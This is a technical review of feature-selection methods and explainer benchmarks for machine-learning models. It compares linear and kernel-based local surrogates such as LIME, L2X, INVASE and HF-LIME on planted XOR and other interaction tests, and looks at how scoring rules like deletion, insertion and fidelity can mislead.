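A search for interactions should therefore start with every feature included. Backward search does this by design, and Chen and colleagues start with equal positive weights. Jitkrittum and colleagues restarted their L1-limited searches 20 times from random weights.

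The choice of kernel also affects how easily a search can find the features, although both the Laplace and Gaussian kernels can represent the relevant functions. The Laplace kernel, which uses the absolute difference between values, gives a first-order signal at zero for any main effect, however curved. The Gaussian kernel responds near zero only to linear effects. These results assume unlimited data, so they do not show how many samples a search would need.

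### Recent kernel selection methods and their tests

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) uses joint HSIC in another way, dividing it among the features with Shapley values.

In XOR, the two coins have a positive HSIC only as a pair, so they split it equally and each gets a positive value. An irrelevant coin gets a slightly negative value because adding it to the pair lowers the HSIC. Ranking features by these values would therefore find the pure interaction that HSIC Lasso misses.

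Many recent tests of interactions do not include a pure one. One of the test functions in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses four of 20 independent Gaussian features:

$$Y = e^{X_1}\tanh(X_2X_3) + e^{-|X_4|}\tanh(X_1X_2) + e^{X_1X_2}\sin(X_3X_4)$$

None of the four features has a main effect, because the positive and negative values of each term cancel. But $X_1$ changes the spread of the output, so a feature-wise kernel could still detect it.

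The same applies to *Non-linear feature selection via HSIC-SCOPE*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python package skscope. It replaces the penalty in HSIC Lasso with a fixed limit on the number of features, and uses the same interaction model on which Yamada and colleagues tested HSIC Lasso. With 500 samples of 1,000 features, the method recovers all three true features, while a linear version misses the squared one. It still uses one kernel per feature, so the limit would not help with XOR.

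### Results on real data

A method's success on XOR was a poor guide to its performance on real data. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran nine of their methods on 22 datasets and measured the error of a kernel model trained on the selected features. L1-limited LSMI was best or joint best on 11 datasets. Forward LSMI came second with seven, even though it failed on XOR about half the time. The Lasso was best or joint best on four, although it could not run on the eight datasets with more than two classes. L1-limited HSIC and Relief, both perfect on XOR, were best or joint best on one and two datasets respectively.

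Chen and colleagues compared their method with mRMR, BAHSIC and mutual information on 12 datasets, including gene, image and voice data. Classifiers trained on the features their method selected were the most accurate in the large majority of cases. The comparison included no linear method, so it does not show how much the kernel contributed.

The Shapley version of HSIC beat HSIC Lasso on five of seven datasets and tied on one when a Gaussian process, a kernel-based prediction model, used the top 20% of features from each method. The true features of these datasets are unknown, so the gains could come as easily from better handling of redundancy or curved effects as from better handling of interactions.

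## Benchmarks for explainers: planted interactions and how selected features are scored

The comparison of eleven selection methods measured how well each one finds features in data. To benchmark an explainer, researchers also train a black-box model on data generated from a known formula, then check whether the explainer recovers the features in the formula. This is closer to how people use local surrogates, but the trained model may not use the interaction that the researchers planted, which adds a source of error.

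### Four datasets with known features

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) built four datasets for testing explainers. Three of them had also worked on the conditional covariance method described above. In each dataset, a formula gives every sample a score $s$, and the label is 1 with probability $e^s/(1+e^s)$.

| Dataset | Score $s$ | True features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | $X_1$, $X_2$ |
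| Orange skin | $X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2+X_4^2-4$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | $X_1$ to $X_4$ |
| Switching | Orange skin on $X_2$ to $X_5$, or nonlinear additive on $X_6$ to $X_9$ | $X_1$ and the group in use |

The features are independent standard normal variables, except for $X_1$ in the switching dataset. There, $X_1$ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3, and the centre determines which group of features sets the label. (The paper contradicts itself on which centre goes with which group, but the design is the same either way.)

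The XOR dataset contains a pure interaction. The label is more likely to be 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same sign, but $X_1$ alone is uninformative because $X_2$ is positive as often as negative. The score in the orange skin dataset is instead a sum of single-feature functions.

The nonlinear additive dataset has four true features, but $X_1$ alone determines nearly every label. In about 94% of samples, the sine term in $X_1$ is larger than 10 in absolute value, while the other three terms add up to about 3 on average. A network could therefore fit the data well while almost ignoring the other features.

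Chen and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers on each dataset and explained it with six methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit linear surrogates. Saliency ranks features by the size of the network's gradient, and Taylor multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's output and its output at a reference input, and traces it back to the features. Chen and colleagues developed the sixth method, L2X.

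They scored each method on 10,000 samples per dataset by ranking the features and taking the median rank of the true ones. The best possible score is 1.5 with two true features, 2.5 with four and 3 with five. However, the median can hide a missed feature. If four true features rank 1, 2, 3 and 10, the median is still 2.5. In the switching dataset, an explainer could rank the switch $X_1$ last and still get a perfect score. XOR doesn't have this problem, because the median of two ranks is their average.

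### How L2X selects features

LIME fits a new surrogate for every input. L2X instead trains a single selector network on many inputs, together with a predictor network. Each training step has four parts:

1. The selector gives every feature of an input a weight.
2. A random draw picks up to $k$ features, favouring those with large weights, and the other features become zero.
3. The predictor estimates the black-box model's output probabilities from the features that remain.
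4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to improve the estimate.

A yes-or-no draw has no gradient, so L2X uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick and multiplies each feature by a number close to 0 or 1. After training, the selector runs once on each new input, and the $k$ features with the largest weights form the explanation.

Write $P(y \mid X)$ for the black-box model's probabilities, $X_S$ for the input with only the selected features, and $g$ for the predictor. Training maximises

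$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_y P(y \mid X)\,\log g(y \mid X_S)\Big]$$

Up to a constant, this is a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the output. L2X can therefore detect pure interactions, such as the XOR of two fair coins, where the pair carries one bit of information about the output.

The selector still has to sample both true features together. With ten features, equal starting weights and $k = 2$, about 2% of random draws contain both. With 100 features, only 0.02% do, so a pure interaction would be much harder to learn.

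### Why a linear surrogate can pass the XOR test

DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and L2X had the best median ranks on the XOR dataset. All six methods came close to the optimum on orange skin, where L2X and LIME were the most stable from one sample to the next. L2X did best on the other two datasets.

Kernel SHAP can give both features of an XOR a value of zero, but not with every baseline. Suppose the input has $X_1 = 1.5$ and $X_2 = 1$, and the baseline is the average of the data, where both features are 0. A network that had learned the formula exactly would give these outputs:

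| Features taken from the input | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ only | 0 | 0.50 |
| $X_2$ only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Each of the two features adds nothing if it joins first and 0.32 if it joins second, so both get a Shapley value of 0.16 and the other eight features get zero. The paper doesn't state its baseline. Averaging over the dataset would give the same result, because positive and negative products cancel and leave an average probability of 0.5 in the first three rows.

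A baseline of (−1.5, −1) would give both features a value of zero, because the output there is the same as at the input. Kernel SHAP passes this XOR test because the data are centred on the point where the output is neutral. Ten features also give only 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, few enough to evaluate them all.

LIME's default settings work much less well for XOR. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both in their top quartile. With ten columns and default bins, the linear fit to the score $X_1X_2$ gives each a weight of about 0.05. With 5,000 samples, the sampling error of each weight is about 0.03, so one of the eight unused features will often rank above $X_1$ or $X_2$.

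On the orange skin dataset, the same bins help LIME. Before proximity weighting, each true feature gets a weight of +1.14 when its value falls in an outer quartile and −1.14 when it falls in an inner one. The weight has the same magnitude for every input, which would explain LIME's stability on this dataset.

The XOR result also depends on what the network learned. Chen and colleagues inferred from the error rate that their networks had captured the true features. But the XOR labels are so noisy that even a perfect model would misclassify about 37% of samples, compared with 50% for guessing. In about 22% of samples, $X_1X_2$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, which puts the correct probability within 0.03 of one half. Small errors in the network could easily outweigh the effect of the two true features in these samples.

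### True features that change with the input

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. It trains a selector, a predictor that uses only the selected features, and a baseline network that uses all the features. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, the predictor learns from the true labels, not from an existing model's outputs. INVASE therefore explains its own predictor, whereas L2X can explain any model.

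The INVASE benchmark has six datasets. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, describe a version with eleven standard normal features. Syn1 uses the XOR formula on $X_1$ and $X_2$, Syn2 uses orange skin on $X_3$ to $X_6$, and Syn3 uses a nonlinear additive formula on $X_7$ to $X_{10}$, with a factor of 10 in place of 100. In the other three datasets, the sign of $X_{11}$ determines which of two formulas applies:

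| Dataset | $X_{11}$ negative | $X_{11}$ zero or positive |
|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | XOR | Orange skin |
| Syn5 | XOR | Nonlinear additive |
| Syn6 | Orange skin | Nonlinear additive |

In Syn4, an input has three true features if $X_{11}$ is negative and five otherwise. A method that always selects five features can reach a precision of at most 0.60 on the three-feature (XOR) inputs, so a method that can vary the number it selects has an advantage.

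Oosterhuis and colleagues trained several methods on 10,000 samples. They measured prediction quality by AUROC, the probability that a random positive sample scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table gives their results for Syn4.

| Method | True features found | Selected features that are false | Inputs where $X_{11}$ is selected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
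| All features | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0.558 |
| True features only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.818 |
| L2X | 79% | 35% | 57% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 91% | 10% | 56% | 0.792 |
| SUWR | 98% | 20% | 100% | 0.810 |

INVASE predicts well although it leaves out $X_{11}$ for almost half the inputs. Its selector receives $X_{11}$ and can pass on information about it through the choice of features. If the selector includes $X_1$ and $X_2$ only when $X_{11}$ is negative, the predictor can infer the sign of $X_{11}$ without receiving it. The explanation then omits the feature that all the others interact with.

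Oosterhuis and colleagues call this leakage. They prove that a selector avoids it only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected features. Their method, SUWR, satisfies this condition by revealing features step by step and using only the values already revealed to choose what to reveal next.

These experiments also show that a network can easily miss a pure interaction. On Syn1, the network trained on all eleven features had an AUROC of 0.578, while one trained on only the two true features reached 0.700. An explainer applied to the weaker network could fail to find $X_1$ and $X_2$ because the network barely uses them.

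### Interaction benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Building the network by hand is one way to avoid this uncertainty. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets a network's weights so that the network computes a chosen function exactly. In its interaction test, an on/off feature switches the weight of a numerical feature between two values. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the benchmark's reference attributions, so lower is better.

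| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| LIME, Lasso | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that methods with a linear surrogate tend to do worse on strongly nonlinear models. The AND and OR results are weak evidence for this. Kernel SHAP's error is about 35 times that of Shapley value sampling, but both methods estimate the same quantity, so the likely cause is poor estimation, for example from too few samples.

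These errors also measure how each method divides credit among features, not whether it selects the right ones. A method could rank both interacting features at the top and still have a large error. None of the four tests is designed to include a pure interaction. A user can build XOR from the benchmark's AND, OR and NOT operations, but the benchmark provides no reference attributions for general formulas.

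A continuous XOR appears in Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. The label is the sign of $s_1s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent normal signals that the model doesn't see directly. It sees three features that also contain a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove the disturbance and takes the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. A feature like $x_3$, which improves predictions without being related to the label, is called a suppressor. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave $x_3$ substantial importance, which Gjølbye and colleagues count as a false positive.

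LIME is right to report $x_3$ if the user wants to know what the model uses, but wrong if the user wants to know which measurements carry information about the label. The gradient of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$ is $s_2$ for $x_1$, $s_1$ for $x_2$ and $s_1-s_2$ for $x_3$, so at $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$ the classifier's score is as sensitive to $x_3$ as to $x_1$.

The proposed remedy, PatternLocal, keeps the linear surrogate but measures how each feature covaries with the surrogate's predictions on real data near the input. In the example, the contributions of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ to the suppressor's covariance with the predictions cancel, so its importance is zero.

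Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on XOR images from the XAI-TRIS benchmark. Each image contains two block shapes, and the class depends on the combination of their signs. They required the networks to exceed 90% accuracy and tuned every explainer's settings. PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and the gradient methods, so changing how an analyst reads a linear surrogate can help even on an XOR task.

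*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates an explainer's errors from the model's by running each test twice. One run uses the true formula as the black-box model, and the other uses a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network trained on noisy samples of the formula. The eight formulas include an XOR with a separate main effect.

Oh's method compares a feature's effect in the background data with its effect alongside the input's other values. With the true formulas, 99.8% of the pairs it ranked highest were real interactions. With trained models, the share fell to 86–91%, compared with 94–95% for k-SII, an extension of Shapley values to groups of features. Part of this drop occurs because trained models can contain interactions that the formulas lack. The synthetic test did not include LIME.

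Some recent benchmarks with known answers contain no planted interaction. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compares its method's explanations with those of LIME and SHAP on linear, additive nonlinear and piecewise functions. A good result on these functions is weak evidence that a method can find features that matter only in combination.

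### Five scores applied to one small model

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of dataset. Consider a black-box model with five on/off features, A to E, and the output

$$f = C + 0.5M$$

where $M$ is 1 if A and B match (both on or both off) and 0 otherwise. The model ignores D and E. All five features are on in the explained input, so the output is 1.5. With balanced samples, C has a main effect of 1, and A and B form a pure interaction. The table scores three possible selections of three features.

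| Score | C, D, E | A, C, D | A, B, C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the true features | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| R-squared of a linear surrogate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deletion: drop in output with the selected features off | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Insertion: output with only the selected features on (target 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Retraining: R-squared without the selected features (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

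Recall is the only score in the table that ranks the correct selection first, with no ties. But a correct explanation can have low recall if the model differs from the formula. If a network trained on this formula learned only the effect of C, a faithful explanation would leave out A and B, and its recall would be 0.33.

Fidelity on held-out perturbations cannot distinguish the three selections if the surrogate is linear. C accounts for 80% of the output's variance, and including A and B does not improve a linear fit. Testing on new samples guards against overfitting but doesn't change this. A surrogate that can model interactions would reach an R-squared of 1 with the correct selection and 0.80 with either of the other two selections.

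Deletion gives a higher score to the selection that contains only half of the interaction than to the correct one. Turning off A creates a mismatch and lowers the output, but turning off B as well restores the match. The correct selection therefore scores no higher than C with two irrelevant features.

Insertion starts with every feature off, so A and B already match. Turning on C is enough to reproduce the original output, so a selection that includes C but misses the interaction gets a perfect score. If insertion turns features on one at a time, the correct selection can look worse. In the order C, A, B, the output goes from 1.5 to 1.0 and back to 1.5, while in the order C, D, E it stays at 1.5.

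Chen and colleagues used a form of insertion to test L2X on film reviews averaging 231 words. When they blanked out all but ten words of each review, the classifier's prediction stayed the same for 90.8% of reviews. This is good evidence that the ten words are enough to produce the prediction, but not that they include every word the classifier used. Scoring only the predicted class also hides interactions. If the small model above predicted "positive" whenever $f$ exceeded 0.75, C alone would determine every prediction.

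Retraining measures how well a new model can predict after the selected features are removed. It avoids running the original model on unnatural inputs, but it measures the information in the data instead of what the original model used. In the small model, removing A destroys the interaction as completely as removing both A and B, so a selection with only half of the pair scores the same as the correct one. If the data contained copies of A, B and C, the new model could use those, and even the correct selection would appear worthless.

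Training a new model on only the selected features has a different problem when the selection changes with the input, because the choice of features can itself reveal the output. For the XOR of two coins, a selector could pick an irrelevant coin D when the output is 1 and another irrelevant coin E when it is 0. A predictor trained on these selections would be right every time. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), L2X reached 96% accuracy on images of handwritten digits while selecting a single pixel per image.

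Oosterhuis and colleagues found the same problem in a test built on interactions. The features were ten fair coins with values 0 and 1, and the output was the square of $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots + x_9x_{10}$. TabNet, a neural network with built-in feature selection, predicted the output perfectly with only two features per input, which is impossible without leakage because two coins do not determine the sum. The selectors L2X, INVASE and REAL-X also did better than is possible without leakage.

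Stability measures how much an explanation changes when the explainer runs again on the same input. A rule that always returned C, D and E would be perfectly stable but always miss the interaction. A correct explainer can also be unstable. If any of five synonyms is enough to produce a prediction and $K$ is 2, there are ten equally good pairs, and different runs may return different ones.

In Oh's experiments, k-SII recovered more of the true pairs than his method, but its rankings were less stable. With fresh background samples, the rank correlation between repeated rankings was 0.77 for k-SII and 0.86 for his method.

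Stability is still useful for checking other comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that rerunning LIME on an unchanged input altered its feature ranking more than binning a numerical feature did. A difference between two selection rules therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same rule.

### Requirements for a fair test of linear against kernel selection

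None of these benchmarks compares a linear surrogate with a kernel surrogate. A fair comparison would need a model known to use the planted interaction. The simplest such model is the formula itself. For a trained model, researchers can use the same four-output check as for AND and XOR. Holding the other features fixed, they add the two outputs where the two features are equal (both 1 or both −1) and subtract the two where the features differ. For the continuous XOR formula of Chen and colleagues, the result should be 0.92. A network that ignores the interaction would give a value near zero, even if its error rate looked acceptable.

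Both surrogates also need identical samples, with the same outputs, feature coding and proximity weights. Otherwise a better result could come from better sampling, as it could have in GraphLIME's noise-feature test. Sharing samples adds no computation, because the black-box model needs to run on them only once. The test should use several random seeds, since a single set of samples could favour either method by chance.

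Both methods must select the same number of features, $K$, because a longer list contains more true features by chance. Using the correct $K$ makes the results easy to interpret, but users rarely know the correct value, so the test should also include values that are too small and too large. Both methods should also refit the same type of model. If one refits a linear model and the other a kernel model, the difference in their fidelity scores depends on the final models as well as the selected features.

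The test needs both pure interactions and mixed ones, whose features also have main effects. Linear selection could look as good as any alternative if the test used only AND, and would look useless if it used only balanced XOR. The design must also specify how inputs are sampled, because the sampling determines whether an XOR is pure.

Benchmarks should include the kernel method with both feature-wise kernels and a joint kernel, since only the joint version can detect a pure interaction. A linear regression that includes the products of all pairs of features would be a useful control. It can represent an XOR of two features without a kernel, so it would show whether any gain comes from the kernel or from considering features together.

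## Nonlinear local surrogates: HF-LIME and its forerunners

Several methods replace LIME's linear surrogate with one that can fit curves or interactions. Their developers usually report fidelity but seldom check which features the surrogate selects. A recent example is HF-LIME (high-fidelity LIME), which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu introduced as mLIME in *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (2025). They renamed it and tested it on more datasets in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2026). HF-LIME fits black-box models much more closely than LIME does, but a closer fit does not always change which features rank highest.

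### How HF-LIME samples around the input

Instead of sampling across the whole range of the data and reweighting, as LIME does by default for tables, HF-LIME draws its samples around the explained row and weights them equally. Each sample takes three steps:

1. Pick a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
2. Pick a distance $r$ with probability proportional to $K(r)\,r^{n-1}$, where $K$ is the proximity kernel and $n$ is the number of features.
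3. Move that distance from the explained row and run the black-box model there.

Shrestha and colleagues took this technique, N-ball sampling, from an earlier method, LEMON. They use a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ and cut it off at the radius that contains 99.9% of the samples. This amounts to adding independent normal noise to every feature and discarding the most distant 0.1% of samples.

HF-LIME therefore handles dependent features only in a limited sense. It is meant to relax the assumption that features are independent, but its sampling ignores correlations in the data. Dependence can enter only through the surrogate's interaction terms, which describe how features combine in the black-box model, not how they vary together in the data.

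Ignoring correlations between features can produce many unrealistic samples. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) tested this on two almost perfectly correlated measurements of breast tumours, mean radius and mean perimeter. Independent noise put 66% of samples in sparsely populated regions, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For a weakly correlated pair, both figures were about 7%.

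### From splines to feature scores

HF-LIME's surrogate is a MARS model (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which is built from hinge functions. The hinge $(x-t)_+$ equals $x-t$ above the knot $t$ and 0 below it, and $(t-x)_+$ is its mirror image. With the knot at 0, the two hinges sum to $|x|$, which a linear fit can miss. A product of hinges on different features represents an interaction.

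The fitting algorithm first adds the terms that most improve the fit, then removes those that contribute too little to justify their complexity. The user sets the maximum number of features that can be multiplied together in a term. Shrestha and colleagues don't report the value they used, so it is unclear whether their fitted surrogates included interactions.

MARS can miss a pure interaction even when its settings allow products. It builds each product by multiplying an existing term by a new hinge, so one of the features usually has to enter the model first. Forward search had the same problem with XOR. For a smooth product such as $x_1x_2$, sampling around the explained row usually avoids this problem, as it did for a linear fit.

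A fitted MARS model is a list of terms, so HF-LIME needs a further rule to score the features. It takes each term's coefficient as that term's contribution, then aggregates the coefficients of all terms that involve the same feature or combination of features. The paper doesn't specify whether positive and negative coefficients can cancel, and this matters a great deal. A straight line can be written as

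$$x = (x)_+ - (-x)_+$$

The coefficients are 1 and −1, so adding them gives a clearly relevant feature a score of zero. Adding their absolute values gives 2, the same score as for $|x|$. The result also depends on where the knot is. If it is at the lowest sampled value, a single hinge with a coefficient of 1 describes the same line, so both sums are 1.

### Fidelity on five datasets

Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on data about wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease. On each dataset they explained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network, using six kernel widths. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the surrogate's output and the black-box probability on 50,000 samples around each input.

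The baselines were LIME and LEMON. LEMON combines N-ball sampling with a linear surrogate, so it works as an ablation. The difference between LIME and LEMON comes mainly from the sampling, and the difference between LEMON and HF-LIME comes from the surrogate. The table gives the RMSE (lower is better) at LIME's default width.

| Dataset | Forest: LIME | Forest: LEMON | Forest: HF-LIME | Network: LIME | Network: LEMON | Network: HF-LIME |
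|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

Across all 90 settings, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore came from better sampling. The spline surrogate also helped, as HF-LIME's error was on average 32% lower than LEMON's. It was lower in 83 settings, equal in five and higher in two. This reduction averaged 47% for random forests and 23% for neural networks.

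The comparison with LIME probably overstates the gain. The test samples come from the same distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which favours both. LIME's fits were also sometimes extremely poor. Always predicting 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5, but LIME's RMSE was higher than that in four of the 15 default-width settings. It can be that high because a linear surrogate can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. In a test on census data, Burger found that 18% of standard LIME's outputs for real, nearby records were outside this range.

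At wide settings, these scores are also a poor measure of the fit close to the input. With 13 features, as in the wine data, a typical sample lies about 3.6 kernel widths from the input, and fewer than one in 100,000 lies within one width. Burger showed that an average over a neighbourhood can hide local errors. In a two-feature problem, a logistic surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 near the input, where only 4% of the samples fell.

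HF-LIME's error also varied less across inputs than LIME's. Shrestha and colleagues call this stability, but it does not show whether repeated runs select the same features. They did not test HF-LIME on models with known true features or compare its feature rankings with LEMON's.

### Two forerunners: MAHE and LED-SNA

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAHE, which adds interactions to a linear surrogate. MAHE first fits a linear model to perturbed samples. It then trains a neural network on the same samples and looks for features with large weights into the same hidden units. Such shared weights suggest that the features interact. Finally, it fits a small network for each detected group of features to the linear model's remaining errors. The linear weights stay fixed, so the user can see what each interaction adds.

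Tsang and colleagues compared the surrogate with and without interactions on four black-box models. The table gives the error on held-out samples, measured as 1 minus the AUROC for the translation model and as mean squared error for the others. The table covers only inputs with detected interactions, which made up at least 80% of those tested.

| Black-box model | Linear surrogate | With one interaction | With all selected interactions |
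|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding | 0.0098 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Sentiment | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Images | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Translation | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For one sentence in the sentiment test, which described a film as "not so much bad as bland", the linear surrogate had an R-squared of 0.62. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised it to 0.75, and adding one between "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 0.92. This is better evidence for a nonlinear surrogate than a comparison that also changes the sampling.

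Unlike the HF-LIME experiments, this study also tested selection directly. Tsang and colleagues trained models on formulas such as $10x_1x_2 + x_3 + \dots + x_{10}$ and checked whether MAHE ranked the planted interaction first. They report that MAHE was the only method in their comparison that could both detect and fit the interactions. They acknowledge that the detection step is not guaranteed to find the correct interactions.

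LED-SNA, from *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (Shi, Du and Fan, 2020), changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It keeps neighbouring image patches together when perturbing a picture, and keeps or removes related words together when perturbing text. This makes the samples more natural, but if two words always appear and disappear together, no surrogate can show which one the model uses.

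LED-SNA's surrogate is a support vector regression, a kernel method that ignores errors below a set size. Its joint kernel lets it represent interactions between features. On 1,000 Chinese reviews, LED-SNA had a higher R-squared than LIME for 98.4% of the texts and a smaller error at the explained input for 95%. For six image predictions, its R-squared ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, while LIME's ranged from 0.32 to 0.63.

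These results don't separate the effect of the kernel from that of the sampling. The selection step is also unclear. The algorithm is supposed to return a coefficient for each feature, but a kernel regression has a weight for each sample, and Shi and colleagues don't explain how they get the coefficients from the weights.

### When a better fit changes the selection

It is tempting to treat fidelity as evidence that the feature scores are right. For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) takes a high local R-squared to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's behaviour well. Two small models show why this doesn't follow. Let $u_1$ to $u_4$ be changes from the explained row, sampled as independent standard normal variables:

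$$f_1 = u_1 + u_2 + 2u_1u_2, \qquad f_2 = u_1 + u_2 + 2u_3u_4$$

In both models, each linear term has a variance of 1 and the product has a variance of 4. A linear surrogate therefore reaches an R-squared of 2/6, or 0.33, while a surrogate that includes the right product reaches 1.

With $K = 2$, the linear surrogate selects $u_1$ and $u_2$ for both models. For $f_1$ this is correct, because the model uses no other features. The better surrogate improves the description of how the two features combine but doesn't change the selection. For $f_2$, the same rise in R-squared can change both selected features, depending on how the analyst turns the surrogate into scores:

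| Scoring rule for $f_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | $u_4$ | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate: slope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $u_1, u_2$ |
| Perfect surrogate: slope at the explained row | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $u_1, u_2$ |
| Perfect surrogate: share of variance from terms with the feature | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 | $u_3, u_4$ |
| Perfect surrogate: sum of hinge coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
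| Perfect surrogate: sum of absolute hinge coefficients | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | $u_3, u_4$ |

The last two rows show $f_2$ written in hinge functions with all knots at 0, with one row for each of the two readings of HF-LIME's scoring rule. Under one of these readings, a perfect surrogate produces no ranking.

The slope describes very small changes to the input, for which $u_3$ and $u_4$ don't matter, while the share of variance describes changes as large as those in the samples. If the samples had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, all four features would have equal shares, and below 0.5 $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have the largest shares.

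Burger found that the ranking of features can also change while fidelity stays nearly the same. He explained 250 predictions of random forests that used six features from census data. He fitted LIME's linear surrogate to samples of real records, then refitted it after shuffling columns to break up the relations between features. The mean squared error on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the top feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases. Part of this was sampling noise, since redrawing the samples alone changed the top feature in 8% of cases.

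Selecting features with the same kind of function that the final surrogate uses connects selection more closely to fit. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* criticises LIME for a selection step that doesn't match the surrogate's objective. The paper's method, PL-LIME, fits a piecewise linear curve to each feature, then selects features by shrinking whole curves. This should help with curved effects, but curves in single features cannot reveal a pure interaction.

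### The case for linear surrogates

Linear surrogates tend to vary less between runs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares a linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which softens a tree's splits and tunes them by gradient descent. Both surrogates explain neural networks on eight datasets. Fidelity is R-squared, and stability is the average cosine similarity between the feature scores from repeated runs, where 1 means the scores keep the same proportions.

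| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, but the linear surrogate was more stable on all eight. The difference in stability was often small, and on California housing the neural tree's much better fit seems to outweigh it. The stability gap was much larger on the digits.

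High stability alone is not enough, as *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* also argues. In the same experiments, a linear variant that uses fixed training data instead of random samples was perfectly stable on every dataset, but its R-squared ranged from only 0.26 to 0.76.

Better sampling can also improve a linear surrogate without making it harder to read. *GLIME* describes a method that builds the proximity weights into the sampling distribution, much as N-ball sampling does. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that the GLIME method had higher fidelity than standard LIME on all eight datasets. It also had higher fidelity than the neural tree on breast cancer (0.83 against 0.79) and Ames housing (0.91 against 0.71).

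Linear surrogates also have fewer coefficients to estimate. With 100 image patches, a linear model has 101 coefficients, including the constant. Adding every pair of patches would add 4,950 more, far too many to determine from LIME's default of 1,000 images without further assumptions. MAHE avoids fitting every pair, but in simulations with 100 features, its detection network needed at least ten samples per feature to recover 5 to 15 pairwise interactions reliably. With 10,000 features, ten samples per feature were not enough. Tsang and colleagues recommend using fewer than 100 features, partly to keep training time under 40 seconds. The HF-LIME papers don't report how many samples its surrogate needs to match or beat a linear one.

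Linear selection already has a method for choosing the sample size. Knab and colleagues describe S-LIME, which uses the Lasso path to estimate how many samples a more stable explanation requires.

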